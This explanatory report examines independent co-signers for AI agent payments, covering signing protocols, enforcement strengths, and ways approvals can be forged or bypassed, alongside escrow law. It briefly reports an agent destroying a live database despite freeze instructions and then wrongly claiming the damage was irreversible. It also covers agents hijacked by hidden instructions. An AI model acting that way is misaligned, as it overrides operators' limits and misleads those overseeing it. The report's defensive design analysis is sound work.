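# Independent Co-Signers for Autonomous AI Agents

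## What an independent co-signer is

An independent co-signer is an outside party whose approval an AI agent needs before an action can take effect. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions such as payments or system changes without a person directing each step. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares ordinary language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. Asking a second party to sign is much older than AI. Companies have long wanted two signatures on large cheques, and *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the use of independent witnesses to Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, which named third parties marked with their own seals. It is less clear whether the practice can work as an institution when software proposes the action and the second signer does not work for the software's owner.

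Take a company whose AI agent handles its bills. An invoice arrives for $240,000, and the agent prepares a payment to a supplier account that the company has never paid before. The invoice may be genuine. It may also come from a fraudster who copied a real supplier's letterhead and changed the bank details, or the agent may have followed an instruction that someone hid in an attachment. The parties are:

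- the operator, which is the company that deploys the agent and on whose behalf it acts;
- the agent, which proposes the payment;
- the co-signer, a party other than the agent whose approval the payment needs, and which is independent if the operator does not control it;
- the executor, here the bank's payment system, which carries out the payment and can refuse it if a signature is missing;
- outsiders who may suffer harm without having agreed to anything, such as the real supplier waiting for its money, or the company's creditors if the loss is large enough.

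In this example the operator stands to lose the most, so it already has good reason to stop a payment to the wrong account. If the payment were a bribe, the operator might gain while other people were harmed. The case for an outside signer is different in those two situations.

### Four properties

An approval amounts to independent co-signing when all of the following hold:

1. The action cannot proceed without the signature.
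2. The signer is outside the operator's control.
3. The signature covers one exact action.
4. The signer answers for having given it.

Whether the signature is necessary depends on who checks for it. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of deployment. In the strongest, the system that carries out the action verifies the approval and refuses to act without it. In a weaker one, software between the agent and its credentials checks for approval, and an operator who controls that software can bypass it. In the weakest, the action runs regardless and the approvals serve only as records. The co-signer can therefore veto the $240,000 payment if the bank refuses unsigned orders, but if the company's own software does the refusing, the company can switch it off.

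Separate control is hard to establish because an operator can put different names on components it runs itself. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a claim of independence by asking whether the other side can, on its own, alter the rule, supply everything the check accepts, disable the check, or bypass it. If it can do any of these, the claim fails. The paper counts components under common control as one party. In its example of an agent making a transfer, moving administration of the final check to a separate party raises the number of parties whose cooperation is needed from one to two, although the four components stay the same. Wu, Wang and Zhang also examined a protocol from their own company, Havenlon. Its ordinary route to execution needs five separately controlled parties, but a route that involves replacing a certificate needs only three. A diagram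 of who approves what can easily omit such recovery and maintenance powers.

If the signature does not cover one exact action, an approval for "this week's supplier payments" can be reused, or someone can change the account number after the co-signer has checked it. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a design for controlling payments from digital wallets, requires a new decision when the beneficiary is new, the destination changes or the amount increases. The $240,000 payment would need one because the account is new.

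A signer who faces no consequences for approving a bad invoice earns the same fee whether or not anyone reads it. Those consequences can include paying money, losing a licence or losing customers. Gatekeeper liability is the legal responsibility of a party that could have stopped someone else's wrongdoing by withholding its cooperation. How much of this liability a co-signer should carry is a separate and difficult question.

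### Signatures, keys and hashes

The signature is digital. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines signing a record as attaching a mark that only the holder of a key can produce and anyone can verify.

The signer has two keys, which are very long numbers that a program generates as a pair. The signer makes signatures with the private key and keeps that key secret. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures, and the signer can share it freely because there is no practical way to work out the private key from it.

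A hash is a short fingerprint of a document. A hash function takes a document of any length and returns a string of fixed length, 64 characters in the case of SHA-256, the function that Schrock uses. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For the $240,000 payment the pieces fit together as follows:

1. The agent's software writes the payment order in a fixed format, with the amount, the currency and the receiving account.
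2. The co-signer's software computes the hash of that order.
3. The co-signer reviews the order and, if satisfied, uses its private key to sign the hash.
4. The bank computes the hash again from the order it received and checks the signature with the co-signer's public key. If anyone has changed the account number, or the amount by a cent, the check fails and the bank refuses.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) also uses the example of a wire transfer to argue that an outsider can check the authorisation from the signature without determining which AI agent was acting.

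A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed those exact bytes. Someone may have shown the signer one action while obtaining a signature on another, which Schrock calls a presentation attack and ranks as the gravest risk in the protocol. An operator who controls the list matching names to public keys can also enter its own key under the co-signer's name. Even the right key doesn't give its holder authority. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* points out that two company officers may have to approve a transfer without holding any part of the signing key, while those who do hold it have no legal power to approve the payment.

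### How it differs from other safeguards

Several familiar arrangements have some of the four properties.

| Arrangement | Can stop the payment beforehand | Outside the operator's control | Covers one exact action | Answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User clicks "approve" | If the executor checks | No | Sometimes | Within the company |
| Second employee approves | If the executor checks | No | Usually | To the employer |
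| Monitoring | Sometimes | Usually not | No | Rarely |
| Later audit | No | Often | Rarely | For the quality of the audit |
| Insurance | No | Yes | Depends on the policy | Pays covered losses |
| Co-signing a loan | No | Yes | Covers one debt | Pays if the borrower does not |
| Independent co-signer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The click is the most common of these and often the weakest. Kumaresan (2026), in *counter-sign*, describes present practice as an improvised button in a chat tool, or a message that sets a flag inside one vendor's platform, and notes that in many designs the service requesting approval could also fabricate it. Better engineering can prevent this forgery, but it can't ensure that reviewers pay attention. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance that sending every agent action to a human reviewer leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping.

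A second employee comes closer to being an independent co-signer. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* describes a shared account in which the agent is one signer and at least one human must also sign, which can delay payments by minutes or hours. This stops a bad payment that someone has tricked the agent into proposing. It does much less if the finance director wants the payment to go out, because the second employee works for the same company. Schrock acknowledges that separating the two roles does not prevent approvers from colluding or being coerced.

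Monitoring software tracks what an agent does and may block some of it, but it mainly covers the mechanics of each action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) argues that the facts that decide whether an action is right are often in outside systems that the monitor never consults. Here, the missing fact would be whether the account belongs to the supplier. An auditor can check this, but only after the money has been sent.

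Insurance also applies only after the agent has acted. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an escrow contract pays the user once a verifier reports that the agent broke a stated rule, for instance by sending something to a recipient outside a permitted list. The insurer has no say over the agent's payment, and would be a co-signer only if that payment could not go ahead without its consent.

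The co-signer of an agent's action can veto that action and, depending on the terms, may also owe money. A person who co-signs a loan, by contrast, promises to pay if the borrower does not, but has no veto over how the borrower spends the money.

### Why the idea arose

Agents now hold credentials for actions that are hard to undo. Schrock lists releasing payments, changing beneficiary records, replacing the credentials of live systems and deleting data. Ordinary access controls check whether a user or program is allowed into the system, so they don't stop fraud committed during a valid session.

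Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a coding agent that ran a destructive change against a live database on day nine of an eleven-day project, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The change wiped records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. No human had seen the exact change before it ran. The agent then reported that the damage was irreversible, but a restore worked. The agent's own account was the only record of what had happened.

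Training agents to behave better would help, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that external protocols and systems are also needed to settle how agents will deal with each other and with everyone else. Kolt adds, from a legal perspective, that the usual ways of keeping a human agent honest (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may fail with software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

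The other motive is to have reliable evidence of what an agent did. Figuera observes that commercial tools for tracking agents collect their records from inside the agent or the operator's systems, so a compromised agent can falsify its history and an operator can rewrite it. Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, describe most agent records today as self-attested by an interested party. They consider such records a reasonable baseline, but not enough for a regulator, trading partner or insurer who does not trust the operator.

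This second complaint does not by itself justify a veto. To address it, Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt recording what it observed. The operator cannot forge the receipt, and only the agent's owner, here the company, can decrypt it. The company would have a reliable record of what its agent asked the bank to do with the $240,000, but the receipt would not have stopped the payment. The argument for a veto depends on the harm being hard to reverse.

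### Inside or outside the company

Most technical proposals of 2026 place the approver inside the operator's organisation. Schrock and Kumaresan both wrote Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. In Schrock's draft, each organisation keeps its own directory of approvers. In Kumaresan's examples, a marketing chief and a brand lead approve a social media post, and a controller is the only person who may approve a payout to a vendor. Both drafts are designed so that the service relaying requests cannot forge an approval. The approver is therefore independent of the software supplier but still employed by the operator.

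Other designs use outsiders for part of the process. Salfeld-Nebgen has separate authorities each sign a statement of one fact, such as the validity of a licence, and leaves the decision to a fixed policy. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that controls written by the deploying organisation alone do not settle the authority under which an agent acts. They propose an independent legal registry of agents, with legal terms that software evaluates each time an agent acts. Erik P, in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, uses the model of a cash machine, where a Citibank customer can withdraw $200 from a Bank of America machine only after independent authorities have each verified their own condition. The submission does not require an outside party, though, because it would allow a single provider to run all the components.

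*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its payment standard includes an underwriter, a party that takes on a stated risk for a fee. When an assistant agent acts for a person, releasing that person's money requires approval from the assistant and from either the person or the underwriter. The underwriter has its own money at stake, which gives it a reason to look carefully. But the cover is optional, and if the parties do not agree on terms, the person can sign an override and accept the whole risk, so the underwriter's consent is never required.

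At least two designs require approval from a separate body. In a protocol that Attribit ID summarises, a central authority allows an action, denies it or defers to a human, and actions in the two highest risk tiers wait for that decision. The target time is 100 milliseconds, which is long enough for a computer to apply a rule but too short for a person to make checks such as telephoning a supplier. ObligationSign's *AGTS Protocol Architecture*, a draft on a small project's own website, requires three of four validators, each with its own key, to accept an operator's evidence before authorisation. Neither design shows that independent firms would take on this work, or what they would charge for it.

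Using an outside co-signer therefore needs its own justification. One argument is that an employee cannot reliably refuse an action that benefits the employer. Another is that a criminal who has taken over the company's email may be able to deceive both the agent and the controller, but would find it harder to reach an outsider on separate systems. But the outsider usually knows less. AWS lists it as a mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources and possible consequences behind it, and a company may not want to share all of that with another firm. The company's own controller can ask the purchasing department whether anyone ordered the goods. The controller may well be the better reviewer for a simple misdirected payment. The case for an outsider is stronger when the operator profits and someone else is hurt.

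Whether the arrangement is workable then depends on what the co-signer can actually do:

- Can it see the real payment order and enough of the background to make sense of it?
- Can it judge whether the new account belongs to the supplier, in the time available?
- Can it refuse, and will the bank hold the money if it does?
- Can it pay, or answer in some other way that hurts, if it signs for a fraud?
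- Can it stay independent after years of collecting fees from the companies whose payments it reviews?

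## How a co-signed action is requested, approved and carried out

Two Internet-Drafts of July 2026 set out most of the procedure that the $240,000 payment would need. Schrock's draft on authorization receipts covers the process from the agent's proposal to an entry in a log. Kumaresan's draft on counter-signing covers much of the same process, with different rules for refusals and unanswered requests. Neither is an adopted standard. An Internet-Draft lapses after six months, and the IETF's status page lists Schrock's as an individual submission that no part of the organisation has adopted. Schrock and Kumaresan both have companies in this business, EMILIA Protocol, Inc. and Countersign Labs respectively. Schrock's draft went through six revisions between 6 July and 16 August, some of which narrowed earlier claims.

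In both drafts, an intermediary service carries requests to the approvers and records the results. Schrock calls it the "EP operator", but this report calls it the "approval service" because the operator in this example is the company. The steps below replace the drafts' in-house approver with an outside co-signer that is already on the list of valid signers. The report explains later how the co-signer gets onto that list.

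### The payment, step by step

1. **The agent states the action.** Its software writes a short structured document with the type of action, the amount, the currency, the receiving account, the agent's own name, the policy that applies and the time. Schrock's example is a $2.4 million wire under a policy for wires over $100,000, and the same policy would catch this payment.
2. **The software puts the document into a standard form and hashes it.** Two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order, which would give two different hashes, so a fixed set of rules settles order and spacing. Software must also reject ambiguous documents. If one lists the amount twice, the co-signer's program might read the first figure and the bank's program the last.
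3. **The approval service prepares the text to sign.** It combines the hash with the exact version of the policy, the names of the agent and the co-signer, a random number for one-time use, and an expiry time.
4. **The co-signer signs or refuses.** Its software must build the display from the same bytes that it hashed, which is a partial defence against presentation attacks. Schrock recommends a key that never leaves a physical device and works only after a fingerprint or PIN. The co-signer signs a refusal too, so nobody can later pass it off as a missing reply.
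5. **The bank verifies.** It recomputes the hash and checks the signature, the signer, the policy version and the expiry time against its own clock.
6. **The bank marks the approval as used and pays.** The marking has to be a single indivisible operation, or two copies that arrive together could both get through.
7. **The approval service logs a receipt.** This contains the action, the signatures, the record of use and a proof that the receipt is in the log. An auditor can check it years later without contacting the service.

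Schrock allows the document to carry a scrambled version of the account number, provided that the bank can recompute it. An outside co-signer can't check whose account it is from the scrambled version, so for step 2 someone must also give it the real number.

The August revision of Schrock's draft specifies three possible results for step 5: satisfied, refuse and indeterminate. The result is indeterminate when the bank could not obtain something it needed, such as the current list of cancelled keys. The bank must not treat an indeterminate result as a pass.

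In counter-sign, the agent does more of the preparation. It writes and signs a single request, the "Intent", which names the action, the permitted approvers and their keys, the number of approvals needed, the time limit and the outcome if nobody answers. Kumaresan states that this request carries no authority by itself. But an agent under a fraudster's influence could ask for the approver who checks least, and the draft's procedure for deciding whether an Intent has enough approvals does not compare it with a rule that the bank holds. Schrock's August revision closes this gap by requiring the approvers to match the set that current policy selected independently. A set chosen by whoever presents the approval fails, even if every signature is valid. The $240,000 payment needs this stricter check, against a rule that the bank holds.

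### What each signed item prevents

European law has a precedent for tying an approval to the details of one payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) notes that the rules on customer authentication require the authentication code to be linked to the specific amount and payee. The table lists what the co-signer's signature covers in Schrock's design. The last two items date from August.

| Signed item | What it fixes | Abuse it prevents |
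|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Amount, account and every other detail of the order | Substitution: someone changes the account after approval |
| Policy hash | The exact version of the rules | Someone uses an approval given under one set of rules to satisfy another |
| One-time number | One signature for one request | Replay: someone presents the same approval again |
| Expiry time | The last moment for using the approval | Stale approval: the payment goes out after the facts have changed |
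| Names of agent and co-signer | Who proposed and who approved | Self-approval |
| Audience | The bank that is to act on the approval | Someone takes the approval to a different bank |
| Shared number for the request | One round of approvals | Someone combines signatures from two rounds into one apparent quorum |

In July, Schrock specified that an approval could work at most once "globally". The August revision limits this protection against replay to systems that share one record of used approvals. If the bank ran two payment centres with separate records, each could accept the same approval and the company could pay $480,000. No signature can prevent this, because a signed document doesn't show whether someone has already used a copy elsewhere.

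Schrock's example sets expiry at 15 minutes from issue. That is enough time to read an invoice, but perhaps not enough to phone the supplier and ask about the new account. But with a longer period, the facts behind an approval can change before it expires.

The check against self-approval compares names, so it stops the agent from signing for itself, but a person who controls both the agent and a second name on the list will still pass it.

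The agent may also attach its reason for asking. Schrock offers six categories, including "novelty" for a counterparty the agent has not dealt with before, and a free-text note of up to 280 characters. The signature covers this text but doesn't prove it true. An agent acting on a fraudster's hidden instruction could write "supplier confirmed the change by phone". Schrock therefore requires the co-signer's software to show the note as plain text, labelled as an unverified claim, and forbids any rule that reduces the number of approvals required because of something the agent wrote.

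### How a request can end

A request in Schrock's protocol is always in one of a few states:

- **Requested:** the co-signer has not answered. If the policy needs several signers, an intermediate state records that some have signed.
- **Approved:** enough signers have signed, but the bank has not yet acted.
- **Committed:** the bank has accepted the approval and used it up.
- **Denied:** a signer has refused.
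- **Expired:** time ran out, either before anyone approved or between approval and payment.

The committed, denied and expired states are final. If the co-signer denies a request because the invoice has no purchase order number and the company then finds the number, the agent has to submit a new request.

The draft's diagram has no path from approved to denied, so a co-signer can't withdraw its signature through the protocol, even if it learns two minutes after signing that the supplier never changed its bank. It can telephone the bank, or it can cancel its own key if the bank's policy includes a check for cancelled keys just before payment. Cancelling the key would also invalidate every other approval the co-signer had pending. An outside co-signer would benefit from negotiating a proper way to recall a signature.

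A transfer can be committed even though the money has not arrived. The bank might mark the approval as used and then lose its connection to the payment network before learning whether the transfer went out. Schrock's August revision rules out a retry in such a case until somebody has found out what happened.

If nobody answers, Schrock's request expires and the bank does not pay. In Counter-sign, every request instead specifies a time limit and a default outcome. In Kumaresan's vendor payout example, the controller doesn't respond within 600 seconds, so the default of "reject" applies and the approval service signs a receipt recording the timeout.

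Kumaresan bars a default of "approve" only when a request needs more than one approval, so with a single outside co-signer, silence could count as consent. Kumaresan argues that a compromised approval service can at most delay or withhold requests, and that the safe default then applies. That argument works only if the default is "reject". If the default is "approve", a compromised service can get the $240,000 paid by never delivering the request to the co-signer. A criminal could get the same result by knocking the co-signer offline for ten minutes. Any arrangement that relies on an outsider's veto should therefore exclude approval by default.

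### Rules for several signers

For some payments, the company may want both its own controller and the outsider to sign. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) gives ten conditions for a valid quorum. Every signature must be valid and refer to the same action, and every signer must be on the list for that action in the stated role. The signers must be different people with different keys, and none of them may be the party that proposed the action. Checking for different keys detects a single device enrolled under two names. By default, all signatures must be timestamped within 900 seconds of the first. The whole set fails if any signature is invalid, and an incomplete set does not authorise the action.

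A plain k-of-n rule can leave the co-signer with no veto. If the policy asks for any two of the controller, the finance director and the co-signer, the two employees can approve the payment without the co-signer seeing it. The policy has to require the co-signer's signature specifically. It can name only the co-signer and one other signer and require both. It can also use Schrock's ordered mode, in which the first k people on the list must sign in sequence, with the co-signer among those k.

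Ordering could also let the co-signer check that the controller had approved before it made its own decision. Earlier revisions of Schrock's draft did not prove the order, because each signed text referred to the previous approver's text but not to that approver's completed signature. Someone could therefore prepare all the texts in advance, collect the signatures in reverse order and present them as if they were in the right order. In the September revision, Schrock acknowledges that the old chains did not prove what the draft had claimed, and has each signer sign a hash of the previous completed signature. This shows that one signature depends on another, but not that the second signer read what the first had approved.

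The drafts also treat disagreement differently. In Kumaresan's counter-sign draft, one rejection ends the request, however many approvals it already has. Under a two-of-three rule, any of the three signers can block the payment, even one whose approval isn't needed. Schrock's quorum draft is less clear. It describes a denial as final, but also as adverse evidence that the party relying on the approvals can weigh, and none of the ten conditions counts refusals. Kumaresan's rule is better for a signer whose purpose is to stop bad payments, though it also lets any one signer obstruct the company.

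Another exception to avoid in Counter-sign is the "vouched" approver, whose decision the approval service attests to without the approver's signature. Kumaresan permits this for a single approver but not for quorums above one. If an outside co-signer were vouched for in this way, a dishonest service could report an approval that the co-signer never gave.

### Three strengths of enforcement

The process described so far relies on a component that blocks any payment without the signature. The three kinds of deployment in Schrock's draft differ in who can bypass that component.

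| Where the check sits | If there is no valid approval | Who can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| The executor, here the bank | The bank refuses | The bank, or an intruder who controls its payment system |
| Middleware, which is software between the agent and the bank credentials | The middleware withholds the credentials | Anyone at the company who can change the software or use the credentials directly, or an intruder with the same access |
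| Nowhere; the system only keeps receipts | The payment goes out | The agent, or anyone else with the credentials |

Middleware protects against a confused or hijacked agent because the agent never holds the bank credentials. It does little to stop a finance director who wants to pay a bribe. The director can ask an administrator to send the same $240,000 by hand, and the bank will see an ordinary order from a customer with the right login. The company could still show its auditors a receipt for every payment that went through the middleware. Someone might notice that the bribe has no receipt, but only by comparing the receipts with the bank statement.

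*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes an existing product pattern in digital-asset custody in which a rule engine, usually inside a tamper-resistant device, counts the approvals and then signs the transaction with a master key. Even with this hardware, an attacker who compromises the engine and its key bypasses the quorum, however many approvals the rule requires.

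Enforcement by the bank is the only version that gives an outsider a veto, but it covers only the orders that bank receives. A company can avoid the veto by paying from an account at a second bank. It can also split the invoice into three transfers of $80,000, each below the $100,000 threshold, unless the bank adds up payments to the same recipient. Split payments could also get past a wallet built to a proposed interface for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The wallet is a program on the blockchain that carries out an agent's transaction only if it fits a policy on permitted actions, recipients, amounts and dates. The policy must cap each transaction, but a daily cap is optional.

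The Ethereum proposal also shows that enforcement by the executor is not enough to make a check independent. The wallet itself rejects transactions outside the policy, which is the strong form of checking. But the owner of the assets sets the policy and, as a stated principle, keeps the final say. This protects the owner from a bad agent or a dishonest hosting company, but does not protect anyone the owner might want to harm.

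Schrock wants every receipt to declare which of the three classes applies. The draft forbids sellers from advertising a stronger class than they have deployed, which it calls the most common overclaim in the field. Schrock's own reference software does not yet include this declaration in its receipts, according to the draft.

### Who controls the list of signers

The bank looks up the co-signer's public key in a list that Schrock calls the approver directory and Kumaresan the enrolment registry. A company that controls the list can manufacture an approval without breaking any cryptography:

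1. The company generates a new pair of keys.
2. It enters the public key under the co-signer's name.
3. The agent proposes the payment, and the company signs the approval with the matching private key.
4. The bank looks up the co-signer, finds the company's key, and the signature verifies.

The receipt would be correct in every technical respect, and the co-signer might not learn of the payment for months. Checking that the keys are different would not help, since the company can make as many keys as it likes.

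Both drafts include defences against this, but those defences treat the approval service as the untrusted party. In Schrock's design, the organisation that uses the service must sign the directory with its own key. If the service runs the directory, each new entry needs a second signature, from the organisation's administrator or from a group of approvers already on the list. Without that, anyone checking a receipt should treat it only as the service's own claim. In Kumaresan's design, an organisation key, separate from the service's, authenticates every entry, and whoever enrols must prove possession of the private key, which an impostor can do with a key of its own.

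These rules make sense if the approvers are employees and the threat is the supplier of the approval software. But an outside co-signer exists to restrain the company, and both drafts let the company control the list. Without changes, they would allow the company to sign in the co-signer's place.

The list also matters in later disputes. Suppose the co-signer's key is stolen in June, and in July someone produces an approval dated May. The signature is valid, but whoever signed the approval could have written any date. Under Schrock's August revision, a verifier that needs to know the order of events must return "indeterminate" unless it has independent evidence of that order, such as a log entry that others had accepted before the theft. A co-signer that may have to pay for its mistakes has a strong reason to want such a log, because otherwise it could face claims over approvals it never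 gave.

### What the proofs cover

Schrock backs the protocol with formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of a system that a computer can check for every sequence of events the model allows. Checks of the first models prove that, within the system described, nobody can replay an approval, approve their own action, skip the approval steps or pass off a partial set of approvals as complete.

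A later model, made with a tool for analysing cryptographic protocols, combines two approvals, the list of signers, cancelled keys, single use and execution. All ten of its stated properties hold. Schrock also tested two deliberately weakened versions, and both failed. One had no record of used approvals, so the same receipt could trigger the action twice. The other did not require an exact, agreed version of the list of signers, so an outdated or inconsistent list could be accepted. The guarantees therefore depend on someone correctly maintaining both the record and the agreed list every day.

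The models leave out most of what could go wrong with the $240,000 payment:

- how the AI agent behaves, and whether anyone has broken into the computers involved;
- who wrote the policy and whether it is any good;
- whether the clocks and the arithmetic on amounts are right;
- whether the signers are colluding;
- whether the company has deployed one of the weaker forms of enforcement.

The combined model also covers only the case where two named people must both sign. Schrock does not claim a proof for quorums in general or for the new method of proving the order of signatures.

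Testing is also at an early stage. Schrock's three reference verifiers, each written in a different programming language, agree with each other, but one team keeps them all in one repository. In July, a separately written verifier passed 164 test cases from an older set. The August procedure for checking approvals before payment has one implementation and 27 test cases, all from the same repository. Kumaresan's draft also comes with published test cases. A bank would want more testing than this before connecting its payment system to either protocol.

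### Enrolment, removal and emergencies with an outside co-signer

Most of the system can stay the same if the co-signer works for another firm, but control over its rules has to change. In the independent version of Wu and colleagues' agent transaction, a separate party controls the final check, the rule for what counts as approval, and the powers to update and recover the system. If the agent's side controls all of these, the system authorises itself. By that test, adding an outside co-signer does not add a veto if the company can replace that co-signer overnight.

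**Enrolment.** The company can reasonably choose its co-signer, as it chooses its auditor, but it should not deliver the co-signer's key to the bank. The co-signer can generate its own keys and give the public one directly to the bank, which confirms the details with the co-signer using contact information that did not come from the company. The bank would keep its own copy of the list and of the rule for which payments need a co-signature. Schrock's August revision fits this arrangement well because it already requires the approvers and the policy to come from a source other than the party presenting the approval.

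The co-signer will usually be a firm, whereas Schrock's approver is a named person. Under the draft's delegation rules, the firm could authorise a reviewer to sign for payments up to $250,000, for example, but the reviewer's authority would never exceed the firm's own. Schrock recommends at most two such delegations in a chain. The reference software does not yet check this either.

**Removal.** If the company can remove the co-signer at once and on its own, it can do so on Monday, pay on Tuesday and enrol the co-signer again on Wednesday. If removal needs the co-signer's consent, the company is stuck with a firm that has become slow or expensive. Kumaresan's registry supports cancelling a key, but the draft does not specify who may order it. A workable rule would distinguish changes that make payment harder from changes that make it easier:

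- The company, the co-signer or the bank can each suspend a key immediately if they suspect theft, because suspension can only stop payments.
- Removing the co-signer, raising the $100,000 threshold or exempting a recipient takes effect only after a notice period, say 30 days, and the old rule applies in the meantime.
- A replacement takes over only once the bank has enrolled it in the same way as the first.

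The 30 days are only an example. The period needs to be longer than the life of any payment the company might want to slip through, but short enough that a company would agree to it.

**Emergencies.** Suppose the co-signer's systems fail on the day the supplier must receive its $240,000 or it will stop deliveries. The safest remedy is a second co-signer, enrolled in advance and running on separate systems, whose signature the bank accepts in place of the first co-signer's. The policy has to name this alternative, and the second firm should be able to see whether the first was unreachable or had refused, so that the company can't treat every refusal as an emergency.

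The cheaper remedy is an override, in which two company officers release the payment themselves. Whenever the officers declare an emergency, the co-signer can then only advise. Whether that is acceptable again depends on who bears the loss. A company that risks only its own money may be entitled to use an override, and notifying the co-signer and waiting some hours before releasing the payment would still catch many mistakes. If the payment could be a bribe, the override defeats the purpose of having an outside signer.

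Overrides and refusals also need a record that the company can't edit. In the independent version that Wu and colleagues describe, a separate party keeps the evidence of both approvals and refusals, so that those who can carry out the transaction can't suppress unfavourable evidence. For this payment, the bank could send the co-signer a copy of every override, and the co-signer could send each refusal to the log's keeper as soon as it signs it.

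## What the co-signer checks: fixed conditions, attested facts and judgement

A co-signer could follow the signing procedure perfectly without checking whether the new account belongs to the supplier, so its contract has to state what it must check before it signs for the $240,000. The co-signer could confirm that the payment meets conditions written in advance, as an escrow agent does. It could require outside sources to sign statements that the relevant facts are true. Or it could look at the whole transaction and decide whether the company should make it, which takes far more information than the other two.

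### Escrow: payment on fixed conditions

In escrow, two parties who don't fully trust each other leave money or documents with a neutral third party, who hands them over once certain conditions are met. California regulates escrow closely, and the California Department of Real Estate's *Escrow*, a handbook chapter on house sales, describes how it works there.

Suppose the company and the supplier used escrow for the $240,000. The company deposits the money with the escrow agent, and both sides sign joint instructions, for example to pay a named account if the warehouse confirms delivery by 30 June. After that, neither side can change the instructions alone, though one can waive a condition if the waiver doesn't hurt the other. The agent is not allowed to accept instructions with a blank to be filled in after signing. It waits for the deposit to clear, which can take up to ten days, checks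 that its file is complete, and pays.

The agent decides very little. Under the handbook, it has no "discretionary authority". It can't accept a late delivery unless both sides have extended the deadline, and it can't rule that one side has failed to perform. If the warehouse reported that half the goods were defective, the agent wouldn't inspect them.

When the parties disagree about who should get the money, the agent can start a court case called interpleader. The agent hands the money to the court, declares that it has no claim to the money, and leaves the parties to argue. The test in *Pacific Loan Management Corp. v. Superior Court*, a California appeal, is whether the holder disclaims any interest in the property and the court can settle who owns it without the holder taking part. According to the Santa Barbara Superior Court (2026), the judge must still decide whether the claims really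 conflict, whether the agent is disinterested, and who receives the money after the agent's legal fees are deducted.

A co-signer doesn't have this option because it holds no money. If the company and the supplier dispute the invoice, the $240,000 is still in the company's bank account, and the co-signer can only sign or refuse. Refusing favours the company, which keeps the money for as long as the dispute lasts.

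Escrow also has two opposing sides that both agree to the conditions, whereas the company alone would normally instruct a co-signer. That matters if a real supplier delivered the goods and a fraudster then changed the bank details on the invoice. A condition such as "the goods have arrived" would be met, but the money would still go to the fraudster. A better condition would be that the supplier has confirmed the account by telephone, on a number the company had on file before the invoice arrived. A clerk can check that without judging the merits of the deal. But no condition of this kind will stop a bribe if the company paying it writes the conditions.

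### How far an escrow agent must look for fraud

In *Summit Financial Holdings, Ltd. v. Continental Lawyers Title Co* (2002), the California Supreme Court considered a payment that went to the wrong firm. A lender, Talbert, had lent a borrower $425,000 and then transferred the loan to Summit. When the borrower refinanced, Continental handled the money. Continental's title report listed the transfer, but its instructions were to pay Talbert, so it did. Summit never received the money and sued.

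Summit won at trial but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court. An escrow agent must follow its instructions strictly and has "no general duty to police the affairs of its depositors". The court left an exception for clear evidence of fraud, but found no sign that Continental knew of any. Summit was also not a party to the escrow, and the court did not want agents to owe conflicting duties to outsiders and to their own clients.

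On those terms, a co-signer could approve a new account for the supplier even if its own files showed a different one, and owe the real supplier nothing. The company might have a better claim. In a concurring opinion, Justice Werdegar noted that the court had not decided whether such a payment could breach the agent's duty to the borrower, who might have to pay twice.

An earlier California case shows why courts hesitate to ask for more. In *Lee v. Title Insurance and Trust Company* (1968), buyers alleged that the escrow agent knew other people were defrauding them and kept quiet. The appeal court held that the agent had no duty to report suspicious facts unrelated to its instructions, even if it knew them. The court reasoned that such a duty would force the agent to decide whether to believe each thing it heard. The victim could sue it for staying silent about a real fraud, and everyone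 in the deal could sue it for reporting an imaginary one. The court thought that sensible firms would then stop offering escrow.

Arizona requires more of escrow agents, and they still operate there. Under *Maxfield v. Martin*, an Arizona appeal, an agent must disclose facts that a reasonable escrow agent would see as evidence of fraud on a party. In that case, someone had used a home as security for a loan without the owner's knowledge. According to the law firm Osborn Maledon (2008), the court thought the agent should have confirmed the named person's identity. Riker Danzig's *Arizona Appeals Court Affirms Responsibilities of Closing Agents*, an account of a later case, says that an agent must pass on suspicious facts but need not investigate whether they amount to fraud.

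The states don't divide as neatly as these cases suggest. Another law firm's note, Parsons Behle's *An Escrow Agent's Duty to Disclose Fraud*, counts California among the states that require disclosure, and the California handbook tells agents to pass on material facts they learn during their work. The Arizona rule looks like the better model for a co-signer. A co-signer can report that an account is eleven days old and that the request to change it came from a new email address without accusing anyone.

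### Licences, bonds and ownership

California makes up for the agent's narrow duties by regulating who can do the job. The California Legislature's *Financial Code Section 17200-17215* (2010), an older edition of the licensing rules, limits the business to licensed corporations. Each must have a tangible net worth of $50,000 and a main-office manager with five years' experience. Its owners and directors must give fingerprints for a criminal record check. According to the handbook, each agent must also pay for an annual audit by an outside accountant. The state examines each agent at least once every four years, according to the California Employment Development Department's *California Occupational License*.

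The agent must also post a bond, a guarantee on which people with a claim against the agent can draw. Under the California Legislature's *Financial Code section 17202* (1985), which is still in force, the amount depends on 150 percent of the average trust money that the agent owed its clients the year before:

| 150% of average trust money | Bond |
|---|---|
| Up to $250,000 | $25,000 |
| $250,001 to $500,000 | $35,000 |
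| Over $500,000 | $50,000 |

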